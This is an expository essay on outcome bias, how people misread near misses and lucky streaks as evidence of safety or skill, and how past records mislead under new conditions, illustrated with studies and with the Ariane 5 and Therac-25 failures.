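**Outcome bias** means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision maker knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 short medical cases. In one, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate, and the operation succeeds. A second version is identical except that the man dies. The students rated the quality of the physician's thinking from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

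The physician knew the same facts in both versions, so the ratings should have matched. The students gave an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success. Each student saw both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the experiment probably understated the bias.

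For Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 692 people rated the same heart case online, and each of them saw only one version. The differences were larger:

| Who decided to operate | Outcome | Average rating, 1988 | Average rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Success | 0.85 | 1.81 |
| Physician | Failure | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Patient | Success | 1.00 | 1.76 |
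| Patient | Failure | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Neither experiment included a version without an outcome, so the figures do not show whether success raises the rating or failure lowers it.

Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence. Baron and Hershey accept that someone who doesn't know what the decision maker knew can reasonably take a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. Outcomes can also teach people about the odds in later, similar decisions, as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck helps someone estimate how many are red. Baron and Hershey tried to rule out both uses by giving readers all the relevant odds. Some readers may still have suspected that the physician had overlooked something about this patient. That would fit the 2023 result, where the drop was larger for physicians than for patients.

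Most people in the later experiment also saw nothing wrong with using the outcome. When Aiyer and colleagues asked whether it should count, the average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 people said it should not, and even they gave a higher average after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). Telling people to ignore outcomes may not be enough, because those who already agree with the advice don't manage to follow it.

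People count near misses as successes partly because the outcome changes how large the risk looks in hindsight. Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten experiments with 2,043 people, who thought harm had been more probable when it had happened and so were more inclined to call the person involved negligent. A near miss would have the opposite effect, because a risk that caused no harm is easy to remember as small.

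Outcome bias does not appear in every kind of judgement. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to reproduce an earlier finding that chance outcomes affect people's judgements of how ethical a decision was. But some evidence of the bias comes from outside the laboratory. Aiyer and colleagues cite research on basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even a narrow, uninformative one, although a one-point win gives nearly as much reason for concern as a one-point loss.

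### Experiments with near misses

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested whether people treat near misses as successes. In the first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The manager with the near miss received about the same ratings as the successful one, and only the manager whose mission failed was rated differently. An organisation that promoted people on such ratings would therefore reward a lucky manager as much as a careful one.

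In a second set of studies, participants ran a planetary rover day by day and had to decide whether to drive it in conditions that could wreck its wheels. The screens that Dillon and Tinsley published show that two groups saw the same data on wheel failures. One group also read a final paragraph about earlier near misses, and its members were more likely to choose the riskier option.

This could have been a sensible response to new evidence. Suppose engineers put the chance of wheel failure at 30% per drive, and the rover has already survived three such drives. If their estimate has only as much support as ten earlier drives with three failures would give, the three safe drives lower it to 3 in 13, or 23%. If it is based on a thousand drives, it hardly changes. Even at a true risk of 30%, about a third of rovers would survive three drives, so the record is not very surprising.

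Dillon and Tinsley examined this explanation and concluded that the drive had come to feel less dangerous, even though people had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability. They call the estimated probability **calculated risk** and the feeling of danger **felt risk**. They suggest that the two can differ because people work out probabilities by following rules, while feelings of danger come from whatever a situation calls to mind. Somebody can therefore quote the same 30% as before and no longer be worried by it. This is harder to defend than a mistaken estimate, because the person is taking a risk that their own estimate does not justify.

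The same pattern appeared with more familiar dangers. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reports that people who read about earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. This held for both the general public and people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. In a second study, about evacuating from a hurricane, near-miss information still had a strong effect when the stated probability of damage varied. Dillon and colleagues think people mistake good luck for resilience.

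The same small group of researchers did most of this work. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (2021), which reports four studies by a different researcher, links riskier choices after near misses to base-rate neglect, in which people focus on the details of a case and forget how often such cases end badly.

### Why some close calls make people more careful

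A near miss can also make people more careful. *Near-Miss Deterrence* describes two experiments with 2,049 people in which participants who cheated and narrowly avoided punishment then cut their cheating about as much as those who were punished. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter* reports mixed results from research on farmers. Some studies found that farmers were more cautious after a close call, while others found that they saw less chance of a severe injury and felt more in control.

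*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people respond to a near miss according to how they interpret it. Those who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. This held for household evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, among people with different levels of expertise.

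Suppose a tree falls in a storm and lands on the lawn, missing the house. If it damages nothing, the owner remembers that the house came through. If it crushes the parked car where the owner's daughter usually sits talking on the phone, the owner is reminded of what a tree can do. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the first case a **resilient near miss** and the second a **vulnerable near miss**. The owner has the same information about how often trees fall in both cases. Dillon thinks the difference mainly affects how bad the consequences seem, because only the second memory includes a picture of harm.

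In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found that people who read about a hurricane that had left no visible harm became more optimistic, which helped explain why they took fewer precautions. People who read about a near miss with obvious bad consequences took more precautions than that group. Participants' taste for risk stayed the same whatever they had read, so near misses do not seem to make people more willing to take risks in general.

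### What happened after real hurricanes

The hurricane experiments used imagined storms, but de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues studied a real one in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*. Interviewers telephoned 871 residents of flood-prone areas over five days in 2019, while Dorian, which reached the highest hurricane category, was threatening Florida. The storm turned away and never made landfall there. Several months later, 255 of the same residents answered a second survey.

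Their average worry about flooding had fallen from 2.6 to 2.4, a small drop that was probably not due to chance. Their concern about the consequences of a flood and their estimates of its yearly probability and repair costs did not change significantly. This is roughly what Dillon and Tinsley would predict, since the feeling of danger fell and the estimated probability did not.

But the first interviews took place during the emergency, when almost anyone would be more worried than usual, so the residents may simply have calmed down by the second survey. They also became much less averse to risk in general between the two surveys, which suggests that they were in an unusual state of mind during the first. To show that the near miss made people complacent, researchers would need interviews from before the storm formed and a comparison with people it never threatened. A quarter of the residents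 in the first survey also did not know that they lived in an area Dorian could affect, so they may not have experienced it as a near miss.

People's response to another pair of storms is a reason to doubt that the effect is large. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead, and Hurricane Fran threatened them later that year. Dillon reports that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied whether the first evacuation had made people ignore the second warning, and found that it played only a minor role in their decisions. The experiments are good evidence that near misses can lower caution, but the evidence that this happens on a large scale after real hurricanes is still weak.

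### Whether it is a mistake to count a near miss as a success

A near miss and a trouble-free use both end without harm, but they can be very different as evidence. Suppose a system is one of two kinds, which seem equally likely at first. The safer kind has a near miss on 1% of uses and an accident on 0.1%. The more dangerous kind has each ten times as often.

| What happens on one use | Safer kind | More dangerous kind | Probability that it is the dangerous kind, starting from 50% |
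|---|---|---|---|
| No trouble at all | 98.9% | 89% | 47% |
| A near miss | 1% | 10% | 91% |
| An accident | 0.1% | 1% | 91% |
| No accident (near misses counted as successes) | 99.9% | 99% | 49.8% |

In this example, a near miss is as strong a warning as an accident, but it happens ten times as often and hurts nobody. Someone who records it as a success ignores that warning and becomes very slightly more confident when they should be alarmed.

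The example assumes that the observer is unsure how often dangerous situations arise. If the observer is unsure how well a safeguard works, a near miss can be evidence that it works well. Suppose two hospital wards make the same errors equally often, but one has a check that catches 99% of them and the other has a check that catches only half. A caught error is then about half as likely on the ward with the poor check. An observer who starts out thinking a ward is equally likely to have either check should lower the probability of the poor check from 50% to 34% after seeing one error caught.

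Dillon and Tinsley define a near miss as an event in which chance helped prevent the failure, so taking comfort from one is almost a mistake by definition. Medicine's broader definition also includes errors that staff detect and correct before they reach a patient. People outside an experiment rarely learn whether chance or a safeguard saved them, so they have to ask what stopped the harm and whether it would do so again.

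*Correlation Between Self‐Efficacy and Problem‐Solving Behavioral Intentions Regarding Near Misses* mentions a fourth-year nursing student who picked up the wrong intravenous bag because it had been stored in the wrong place. The mistake was caught before it harmed the patient. If the ward scans every bag against the patient's wristband and the scanner caught the mistake, it would probably catch the next one too. But if a colleague just happened to glance at the label, the patient was lucky, and the mistake might have been missed on a busier day.

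Even with the scanner, this would not be an ordinary success, because the bags are still in the wrong place. Suppose the ward picks up a wrong bag 20 times a year and the scanner catches all 20. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, the scanner could still miss up to about 14% of wrong bags, letting nearly three a year through to patients. If it broke down for a month, one or two wrong bags would get past it. It is true that no patient on this ward has been harmed, but that record doesn't show how much depends on one machine.

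However, a long run of near misses is evidence that something more reliable than luck is preventing failures. If a passing colleague would notice only half of the wrong bags, the chance of catching 20 in a row would be about one in a million. After such a run, the staff would have good reason to think they have a safeguard, even if they don't yet know what it is.

Some cases are hard to classify as near misses or successes. In 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two nuclear bombs on board. Drollette, an editor at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, who told officials two years later that only "the slightest margin of chance" had prevented a nuclear explosion, because two wires had failed to cross. An engineer might answer that a bomb's safety devices are meant to keep circuits apart. The absence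 of an explosion in one crash is compatible with both views, but engineers can settle the question by testing how often the same parts would hold in a similar crash.

### How to learn from near misses

Warnings can include what almost happened. Dillon argues that telling people a hazard's costs and probability may not be enough to make them act, because people judge the same facts differently after different near misses. Residents who came through a hurricane without damage may need to hear more about the harm it could have done. For instance, officials could say that the storm turned away 50 miles from the coast, and that on its earlier path it would have flooded ground floors along the seafront with two metres of water. This wording is fair only if the earlier path was a real possibility, because describing every distant storm as a near disaster would exaggerate the risk.

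Considering the decision before the result also helps. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study in which outcome bias was weaker when people had first considered what the decision makers intended. An organisation can do something similar by withholding the outcome until reviewers have judged the plan on what the planners knew. Reviewers could then tell a lucky manager from a careful one.

Organisations can also collect reports of near misses from the people who see them. Tinsley has written that many man-made disasters, if not most, follow near misses, as the Challenger disaster followed O-ring damage on earlier Space Shuttle flights. This means there is often something to learn before anyone dies, though it does not show how many near misses lead to nothing. There are also far more near misses than accidents to learn from. In a study of 1,173 nursing students in China, 87% of the adverse events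 they reported were near misses.

Aviation adopted this idea after an avoidable crash. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system to which pilots and controllers from any company can report such events, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for those who promptly report an unintentional violation. The number of accidents the system has prevented is hard to estimate, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades. But the system does fix the fault that Flight 514 exposed, because a warning from one airline's near miss can now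 reach all the others.

A reporting system works only if people recognise near misses and are willing to report them. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* surveyed 349 nurses and found that only 33% correctly recognised a near miss. Just over half said they rarely or never reported near misses to the hospital's system. Many of them may have fixed the immediate problem and moved on, which protects that patient but doesn't help prevent the same problem for others.

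Managers' priorities also seem to affect whether near misses are reported. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes research by Peter Madsen on two decades of anomalies in unmanned NASA flights. NASA was less likely to report near misses when its safety climate was poor. Reporting improved when the agency stressed safety over other goals or emphasised the project's importance.

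The number of near-miss reports is a poor measure of safety because it also depends on how often staff report them. Suppose a ward has 100 near misses a year and staff report 10 of them. After a campaign to encourage reporting, near misses fall to 80 and staff report 40. The ward has become safer, but its reports have quadrupled. A manager who punishes the ward for the increase will probably get fewer reports next year, whatever happens to the number of near misses.

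## Luck mistaken for capability

People sometimes credit a forecaster or investment manager with skill when the good results came from luck. A near miss usually leaves some sign that luck was involved, but a run of lucky guesses can look exactly like the work of an expert. People act on such runs even when they have good reason to think no expert could exist.

### Paying for predictions of a coin

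Powdthavee and Riyanto (2015), in *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, tested how far this goes with 378 students in Thailand and Singapore, who bet on five coin flips. To show that nobody had tampered with the coins, the experimenters borrowed them from the students, changed them after the second and fourth flips, and had a different volunteer make each flip. Each student had five numbered envelopes, each containing a prediction for one flip. A student could pay 10 tokens to open a flip's envelope before betting. Anyone who didn't pay could open it for free after the flip and see whether the prediction had been right.

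The experimenters could not predict the flips. They put "heads" in half of the first envelopes and "tails" in the other half, so about half the students were sure to get a correct prediction. They then split each half again for the second round, and so on. However the coins landed, about one student in 16 would see four correct predictions in a row. 191 students saw one correct prediction, 92 saw two in a row, 48 saw three and 23 saw four. The method came from a 2008 television programme in which the magician Derren Brown used it to convince someone that he could predict horse races.

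The main results leave out 55 students who bought the first prediction before seeing whether any were right. Among the other 323, about 9% of those who had seen one correct prediction bought the next, compared with 43% of those who had seen four (an appendix gives 10 of 22, or 45%). Only 1% to 4% of students bought after seeing a mix of correct and incorrect predictions. Students who did well on a statistics test were not significantly less likely to buy after a streak.

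Buying could have been reasonable. Suppose a student thought there was a 1% chance that the experimenters knew the results in advance. Four correct predictions are 16 times as likely with that knowledge as by chance, so the student should raise the estimate to about 14%. A winning bet doubled the stake, so an envelope with a 14% chance of being infallible is worth more than 10 tokens to anyone planning to bet at least 72. Powdthavee and Riyanto considered whether buyers suspected a trick, and noted that those who explained themselves mostly mentioned the envelopes' past accuracy. But someone who suspected a hidden method would probably mention past accuracy too.

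In *When Transparency Fails*, Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024) tested this with 750 students in Singapore, after publishing their plan for the experiment. Before the first bet, they showed about half of the students a diagram of the splitting method used to make the predictions. Separately, about half could get a prediction only by donating 10 points to a charity, while the rest paid the experimenters as before.

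| Cost of a prediction | Told how predictions were made? | Took the next one after one correct | After three correct | After four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | No | 15 of 94 (16%) | 6 of 22 (27%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Payment | Yes | 10 of 99 (10%) | 3 of 25 (12%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Donation | No | 23 of 80 (29%) | 13 of 19 (68%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Donation | Yes | 18 of 90 (20%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |

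Powdthavee and colleagues conclude that the explanation weakened people's belief in the streak. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because so few students saw long streaks. Six paying students bought after four correct predictions. If the explanation had made no difference, at least four of the six would have come from the uninformed group about 28% of the time. After two correct predictions, 22% of each paying group bought. In the study's own statistical model, the explanation did not significantly reduce the effect of a correct streak on paying students in any round.

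The effect of asking for a donation is clearer, since chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 9 of 10 against 4 of 11. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that people donated hoping a good deed would keep their luck going. Students who had just seen four correct predictions may also have felt generous. People who got a prediction after a correct streak usually bet in line with it, but that is weak evidence that they believed it, because heads and tails are equally good bets on a fair coin.

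Powdthavee and colleagues describe a swindler who sold currency tips on Instagram, sent opposite predictions to different followers and publicised only the correct ones. Each follower saw only one record and had no reason to think that others had received the opposite advice.

### Why short streaks persuade

In 1971 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a belief in the **law of small numbers**, the mistaken idea that a small sample should closely resemble the population it comes from, as large samples usually do. Someone who holds this belief expects four coin flips to include about two heads, so they think four heads in a row need a special explanation.

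In a 2002 mathematical model by the economist Matthew Rabin, people think about a coin as if they were drawing balls from a small urn without putting them back. If the urn holds two balls marked "heads" and two marked "tails", the chance of drawing heads first is 1/2. Only one of the three remaining balls is then marked "heads", so the chance of drawing heads again is 1/3. Someone who thinks this way gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/6, when for a fair coin it is 1/4. This produces the **gambler's fallacy**, the belief that tails is due after a run of heads.

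The same mistake can make people see too much skill in a streak. Suppose an average fund manager beats the market in half of all years and a skilled one in three quarters of them. The table compares the true probability of two good years in a row with the one a believer in the urn would calculate:

| | Average manager | Skilled manager | Likelihood ratio, skilled against average | Probability of skill, starting from 50% |
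|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 1/4 | 9/16 | 2.25 | 69% |
| Urn reasoning | 1/6 | 1/2 | 3 | 75% |

The believer can even see skill where none exists. If 600 managers all guess, about 150 of them will have two good years in a row. The believer expects only 100, and may conclude that the extra 50 are skilled.

In 2010 Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos extended the model to longer streaks. In their model, people at first expect a streak to end, but if it continues, they decide that something lasting is causing it. The students' bets partly fit this account. In the first experiment, students were about 30 percentage points less likely to bet on heads after a run of heads. In the second, they were 16 points less likely to do so after two heads in a row but 14 points more likely after four.

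The model doesn't fully explain why students bought predictions, because it assumes that people are unsure what produces the results, and everyone knows that coin flips are random. But the students in the first experiment did not know where the predictions came from, so they could have been unsure about the envelopes even if they were certain about the coin.

People also follow lucky streaks outside the laboratory. Powdthavee and Riyanto cite Guryan and Kearney's finding that after a shop sold a ticket that won a large lottery prize, it sold more tickets for the same game the following week. Powdthavee and colleagues cite a 2014 finding by Yuan, Sun and Siu that players of a popular Chinese lottery paid commission to copy the number choices of previous winners.

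### Finding skill among many guessers

No streak in the coin experiments could have shown skill, because nobody had any. In most real cases a few people may be skilled, and the question is how likely someone with a perfect record is to be one of them.

Suppose 10,000 forecasters each make ten yes-or-no predictions. Ten of them are right 90% of the time, and the other 9,990 guess. The chance that a skilled forecaster gets all ten right is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so we should expect 3.5 perfect records from the skilled group. A guesser has a chance of only 1 in 1,024, but there are so many guessers that they produce nearly 10 perfect records. The probability that a forecaster with a perfect record is skilled is therefore

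3.49 / (3.49 + 9.76) = 26%

The next prediction from such a forecaster has only about a 61% chance of being right. A person who gets ten out of ten may well be a guesser, even though any one guesser would almost never get that score.

The answer depends on how common skill is and how long the record is:

| Skilled forecasters among 10,000 | Five out of five correct | Ten out of ten | Fifteen out of fifteen |
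|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 26% | 87% |
| 100 | 16% | 78% | 98.6% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 97.5% | 99.9% |

Each percentage is the probability that a forecaster with that record is skilled. The same short record can be convincing evidence of skill in a field where skill is common and nearly worthless as evidence where it is rare. Chess players differ widely in strength, and luck plays little part in a game, so someone who loses ten games in a row to the same opponent can safely conclude that the opponent is better. Few people who predict next month's share prices have a comparable advantage over other forecasters, so a short run of correct predictions is weaker evidence of skill.

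A larger pool of forecasters makes a perfect record easier to find without changing the probability that the record reflects skill. If someone picked one forecaster at random beforehand and that person then got all ten right, the probability of skill would still be 26%. But a forecaster picked that way has only about a 1 in 755 chance of a perfect record, while a search through all 10,000 will almost certainly find several. People mostly hear about forecasters after someone, such as a journalist, employer or advertiser, has done such a search.

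A new test can separate most of the skilled forecasters from the lucky ones. Suppose the 13 or so people with perfect records each make ten more predictions. The skilled ones will get nine right on average, and the guessers five. If an employer hires only people who get at least eight of the new predictions right, about 86% of those hired will be skilled. The employer should count only the new predictions, because everyone in this group was chosen for getting the first ten right.

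### Why the best record may not show the most skill

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that, at the very top, a better record is not always better evidence of skill, because in some activities an early success makes later successes more likely. For example, a bookshop may put a novel in the window because it sold well in its first week, and the display then helps it keep selling well.

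Suppose 1,000 people each make ten attempts at something. Half are skilled and succeed 80% of the time, and the other half succeed 40% of the time. For half of the people in each group, every attempt is independent. For the rest, the first result decides all ten, so they end up with either ten successes or none. The expected results are:

| Successes out of ten | Skilled people | Unskilled people | Share who are skilled |
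|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 227 | 100 | 69% |
| 9 | 67 | 0.4 | 99% |
| 8 | 75 | 3 | 97% |
| 7 | 50 | 11 | 83% |

Someone who succeeds ten times out of ten is less likely to be skilled than someone who succeeds seven times. Most people with perfect records needed only one success, and the rest followed from it. A record of eight or nine successes includes at least one failure, which shows that the first success did not guarantee the others, so the person probably earned them through skill.

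Stricter selection can lower the share of skilled people among those who remain. Half of the people are skilled before the first attempt. Among those who have not yet failed, the share rises to 67% after one attempt and 74% after four, then falls to 69% after ten. Even skilled people eventually fail if their attempts are independent, so those who remain are increasingly people whose first success led to later ones. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) call this rise and fall a paradox of selection, and show that it can happen even if skilled and unskilled people take the same risks.

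The best results can also be misleading when people differ in how much risk they take. *A normative theory of luck* describes James March's 1991 model, in which firms compete for the highest performance and some have more variable results than others. With enough competitors, the winner is likely to be the firm with the most variable results, even if its average is poor.

Suppose 100 cautious funds return 8% a year on average and 100 reckless ones return 4%, but the reckless funds' returns vary four times as much (standard deviations of 20 and 5 percentage points). If returns follow a bell curve, the best cautious fund will typically return about 20% and the best reckless one about 54%. About 20 reckless funds will beat every cautious one. An investor who picks from the top of a list ranked by return will choose a reckless fund, whose average return is half that of the cautious funds. The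 funds at the bottom will also be reckless, so someone who sees the whole list can tell that the top returns came with large risks.

### The hot-hand debate

Psychologists have long used basketball as their main example of people seeing skill in random streaks. Players and fans believe in the **hot hand**, the idea that a player who has just made several shots is temporarily more likely to make the next. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this with 26 college players, most of whom took 100 shots each from a distance where they should make about half. The players made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gilovich and colleagues concluded that the hot hand was a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion".

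Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a statistical error in this test. The test assumed that a player with no hot hand would do equally well after hits and misses, but in a limited series of shots, such a player is expected to do worse after hits.

Three flips of a fair coin are enough to show why. For each possible sequence, look at the flips that come straight after heads (H) and calculate what share of them are also heads:

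| Sequence | Flips that follow heads | Share of those that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | none to count |
| TTH | 0 | none to count |
| THT | 1 | 0% |
| HTT | 1 | 0% |
| HTH | 1 | 0% |
| THH | 1 | 100% |
| HHT | 2 | 50% |
| HHH | 2 | 100% |

The average of the six percentages is 5/12, or about 42%, although the coin is fair. Counting flips instead of sequences gives exactly half, because four of the eight flips in the table that follow heads are heads. The error comes from giving every sequence the same weight. HHH contains two heads that follow heads, and HTT contains only one tail that follows heads, but both sequences count equally in the average.

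Gilovich and colleagues made the same error by calculating a percentage for each player and then averaging. For a player who takes 100 shots and makes half, the expected difference between shots after three hits and shots after three misses is about −8 percentage points. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this, the average difference rose from 3 points to 13, and 19 of the 25 players with enough data shot better after hits. A difference of 13 points is large, since the best three-point shooter in the 2015–16 NBA season was 12 points better than the median one. Miller and Sanjurjo also found an average difference of 8 points in 28 years of data from the NBA's three-point contest, among the 33 players with at least 100 shots.

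Players and fans were right that the hot hand exists. Miller and Sanjurjo accept that people may still see it when it isn't there, or expect too much from it when it is. Their result doesn't make every streak meaningful. A basketball player's chance of scoring can change during a session because the player's body and concentration change, but an envelope sealed before the first flip can't change in this way.

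The same statistical error can make a forecaster look skilled. Suppose someone watches three coin flips a month and predicts tails whenever the previous flip was heads. Their monthly success rate will average 7/12, or about 58%, across the months in which they make a prediction, even though each prediction has only a 50% chance of being right. Pooling all their predictions instead of averaging the monthly rates removes the illusion.

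### Warnings on fund advertisements

Investment funds often attract money through past results that don't predict much about future returns. Companies mostly advertise their successful funds, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires these advertisements to warn that past performance does not guarantee future results.

Mercer, Palmiter and Taha tested this warning in *Worthless Warnings?* (2010) and found it ineffective. They also tried a more specific one, telling readers that funds that have beaten their peers generally do not go on beating them. According to Financial Advisor's *Mutual Fund Ads Called Misleading* (2010), this worked better but still did not fully dissuade the students in the experiment. The researchers thought even this result was probably too optimistic, because students in an experiment read a warning more carefully than someone leafing through a magazine.

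Later experiments support these findings. In *Fooled by Success*, Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021) asked 167 people to choose between two invented funds with the same average return. One fund's returns had risen steadily for 4, 7 or 11 quarters, and the other's showed no pattern. Only some participants saw the SEC's warning. Across this and the paper's other experiments, people preferred funds with longer runs of success even when the advertisement carried the warning. They understood the warning but did not apply it correctly. A stronger, less ambiguous warning reduced the preference.

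Johnson and colleagues cite the 1985 basketball study as evidence that belief in streaks is a mistake, although Miller and Sanjurjo had already overturned the study's finding. This does not undermine Johnson and colleagues' argument about funds, because the evidence that managers rarely keep beating the market comes from fund returns.

The official wording may fail because it is true of almost any record, good or bad. Even a forecaster who is right 90% of the time cannot guarantee the next prediction, so readers can accept the warning and still think that past returns are a strong guide. The wording that worked better includes the fact they need, that successful funds generally don't stay ahead.

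Palmiter and Taha (2012), in *Mutual Fund Performance Advertising*, argue that the SEC should at least require a stronger warning on advertisements of past returns and should seriously consider restoring its former ban on them. Taha (2021) extends the argument to other advertisements that feature unusually good results, and argues that disclosures cannot stop them from misleading people.

The best objection to a ban is that past returns carry some information. Johnson and colleagues note that some differences between funds persist, partly because some funds charge more than others. But an advertisement can state the fees, so investors don't need ten years of returns to find out which funds are expensive.

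## Applying an old record to new conditions

Even a record that involved no luck can mislead someone who applies it to different conditions. A delivery driver with twenty safe years in a flat, dry city is clearly skilled, but those years reveal little about how well the driver would handle an icy mountain road. A record supports a prediction only to the extent that the new conditions resemble the old ones in the ways that affect success. Identifying those ways is hard because any two situations have countless similarities and differences.

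### What makes a generalisation a good one

Philosophers have long looked for a formal rule of induction that would separate good generalisations from bad ones by their form alone. The simplest candidate lets us infer from "some As are B" that all As are B. Norton (2020) points out in *The Material Theory of Induction* that this rule almost never works. It is reasonable to infer from "some men are mortal" that all men are mortal, but an inference of the same form, from "some men are Greek" to "all men are Greek", is absurd.

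According to Norton's alternative, the material theory of induction, background facts about a subject determine which generalisations about it are good. Human beings share the same basic biology, so we can infer from the deaths of a few that the rest are mortal, but no such fact connects one man's nationality with another's.

Norton's main example is Marie Curie, who by 1903 had extracted a few tenths of a gram of radium from several tons of ore residue. She generalized from a few specks of radium chloride to all its crystals, and other chemists accepted this. A century of research had shown that each substance generally forms crystals of one characteristic type. Some substances were exceptions, such as carbon, which forms both graphite and diamond. But Curie reported only that the crystals looked exactly like those of barium chloride. Barium and radium are chemically so similar that if one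 chloride had a second crystal form, the other probably would too.

The same specks fitted equally well with the hypothesis that all radium chloride is in Paris. A formal rule cannot explain why this would be a silly conclusion, but anyone who knows some chemistry can. The rule of three and the rule of succession are formal in the same way, because they count successes and assume that future uses will be like past ones.

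One objection is that people also learn background facts by induction, so the theory only moves Hume's problem somewhere else. That seems right if the aim is to justify induction from nothing. In practice, the theory still gives a doubter something specific to investigate, such as whether a substance has a second crystal form.

### When the mix of uses changes

The easiest change to handle is one in which the same kinds of use occur in different proportions. If w₁ and w₂ are the shares of two kinds of use under the new conditions, and f₁ and f₂ are their failure rates, then

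new failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂

Suppose a translation program gets 0.1% of simple sentences wrong and 10% of legal ones. If 1% of the sentences tourists translate are legal and the rest are simple, it fails on about 0.2% of them. For a law firm whose sentences are half legal and half simple, it fails on about 5%, or 25 times as often. The firm could have predicted this from the tourists' record if it had included separate error rates for simple and legal sentences, but not from the overall figure of 0.2%.

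The formula doesn't help when the record lacks one kind of use. Before Challenger's last launch, for example, the shuttle's record included no flights in very cold weather. Similarly, if no tourist ever translated a contract, the law firm would learn nothing about f₂ from another ten million holiday translations.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket swerved off course at a height of about 3,700 metres, broke up and exploded. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. It failed in these steps:

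1. The rocket had two identical units for measuring its own motion, one of them a backup. Their software included a function for aligning them before launch. On Ariane 4 this function kept running for a while after lift-off, so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 had no use for it after lift-off, but it still ran.
2. The function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became much larger than it ever had before.
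3. The software tried to store the number in a format that can hold nothing above 32,767. The number was too big, which caused an error.
4. The software responded to the error by shutting down the unit. The backup had already shut down in the same way a fraction of a second earlier.
5. The main computer read an error message from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard to one side. The rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart.

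Every Ariane 4 flight had tested this software, but only at Ariane 4 speeds. A thousand more flights would not have revealed the fault, because none would have produced a number large enough to trigger it.

The engineers had protected several similar calculations against this error and left others unprotected because they believed that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were relying on a background fact of the kind Norton has in mind, rather than simply assuming "more of the same", and that fact was true of Ariane 4. According to the Inquiry Board, they presumably kept the unneeded function because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked. This is often a good policy, since changes introduce new faults. But putting the software on a faster rocket changed the conditions it ran under, even though nobody had altered the code.

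The backup did not help because its designers had planned for random breakdowns, which rarely happen in both units at once. A design fault affects both units whenever they receive the same data.

According to BTW Media, the specification for the inertial reference units left out Ariane 5's trajectory, and tests of the whole control system used simulated outputs in place of the real units. A ground test that fed the expected trajectory into one real unit would probably have exposed the fault without a flight.

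### Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, found that the machine's manufacturer had reused software from earlier models. One of these, the Therac-20, also had hardware interlocks, which are independent circuits and mechanical devices that block the beam when the settings are unsafe. The Therac-25 left much of this protection to the software.

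Two of the overdoses happened at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. The operator had typed the code for X-rays instead of electrons, then gone back and corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The machine then fired a beam far too strong for the treatment.

The clinic had treated more than 500 patients on the machine over two years. Conditions had gradually changed as the operator became faster at typing with practice. A slow typist would not have finished the correction in time to trigger the fault.

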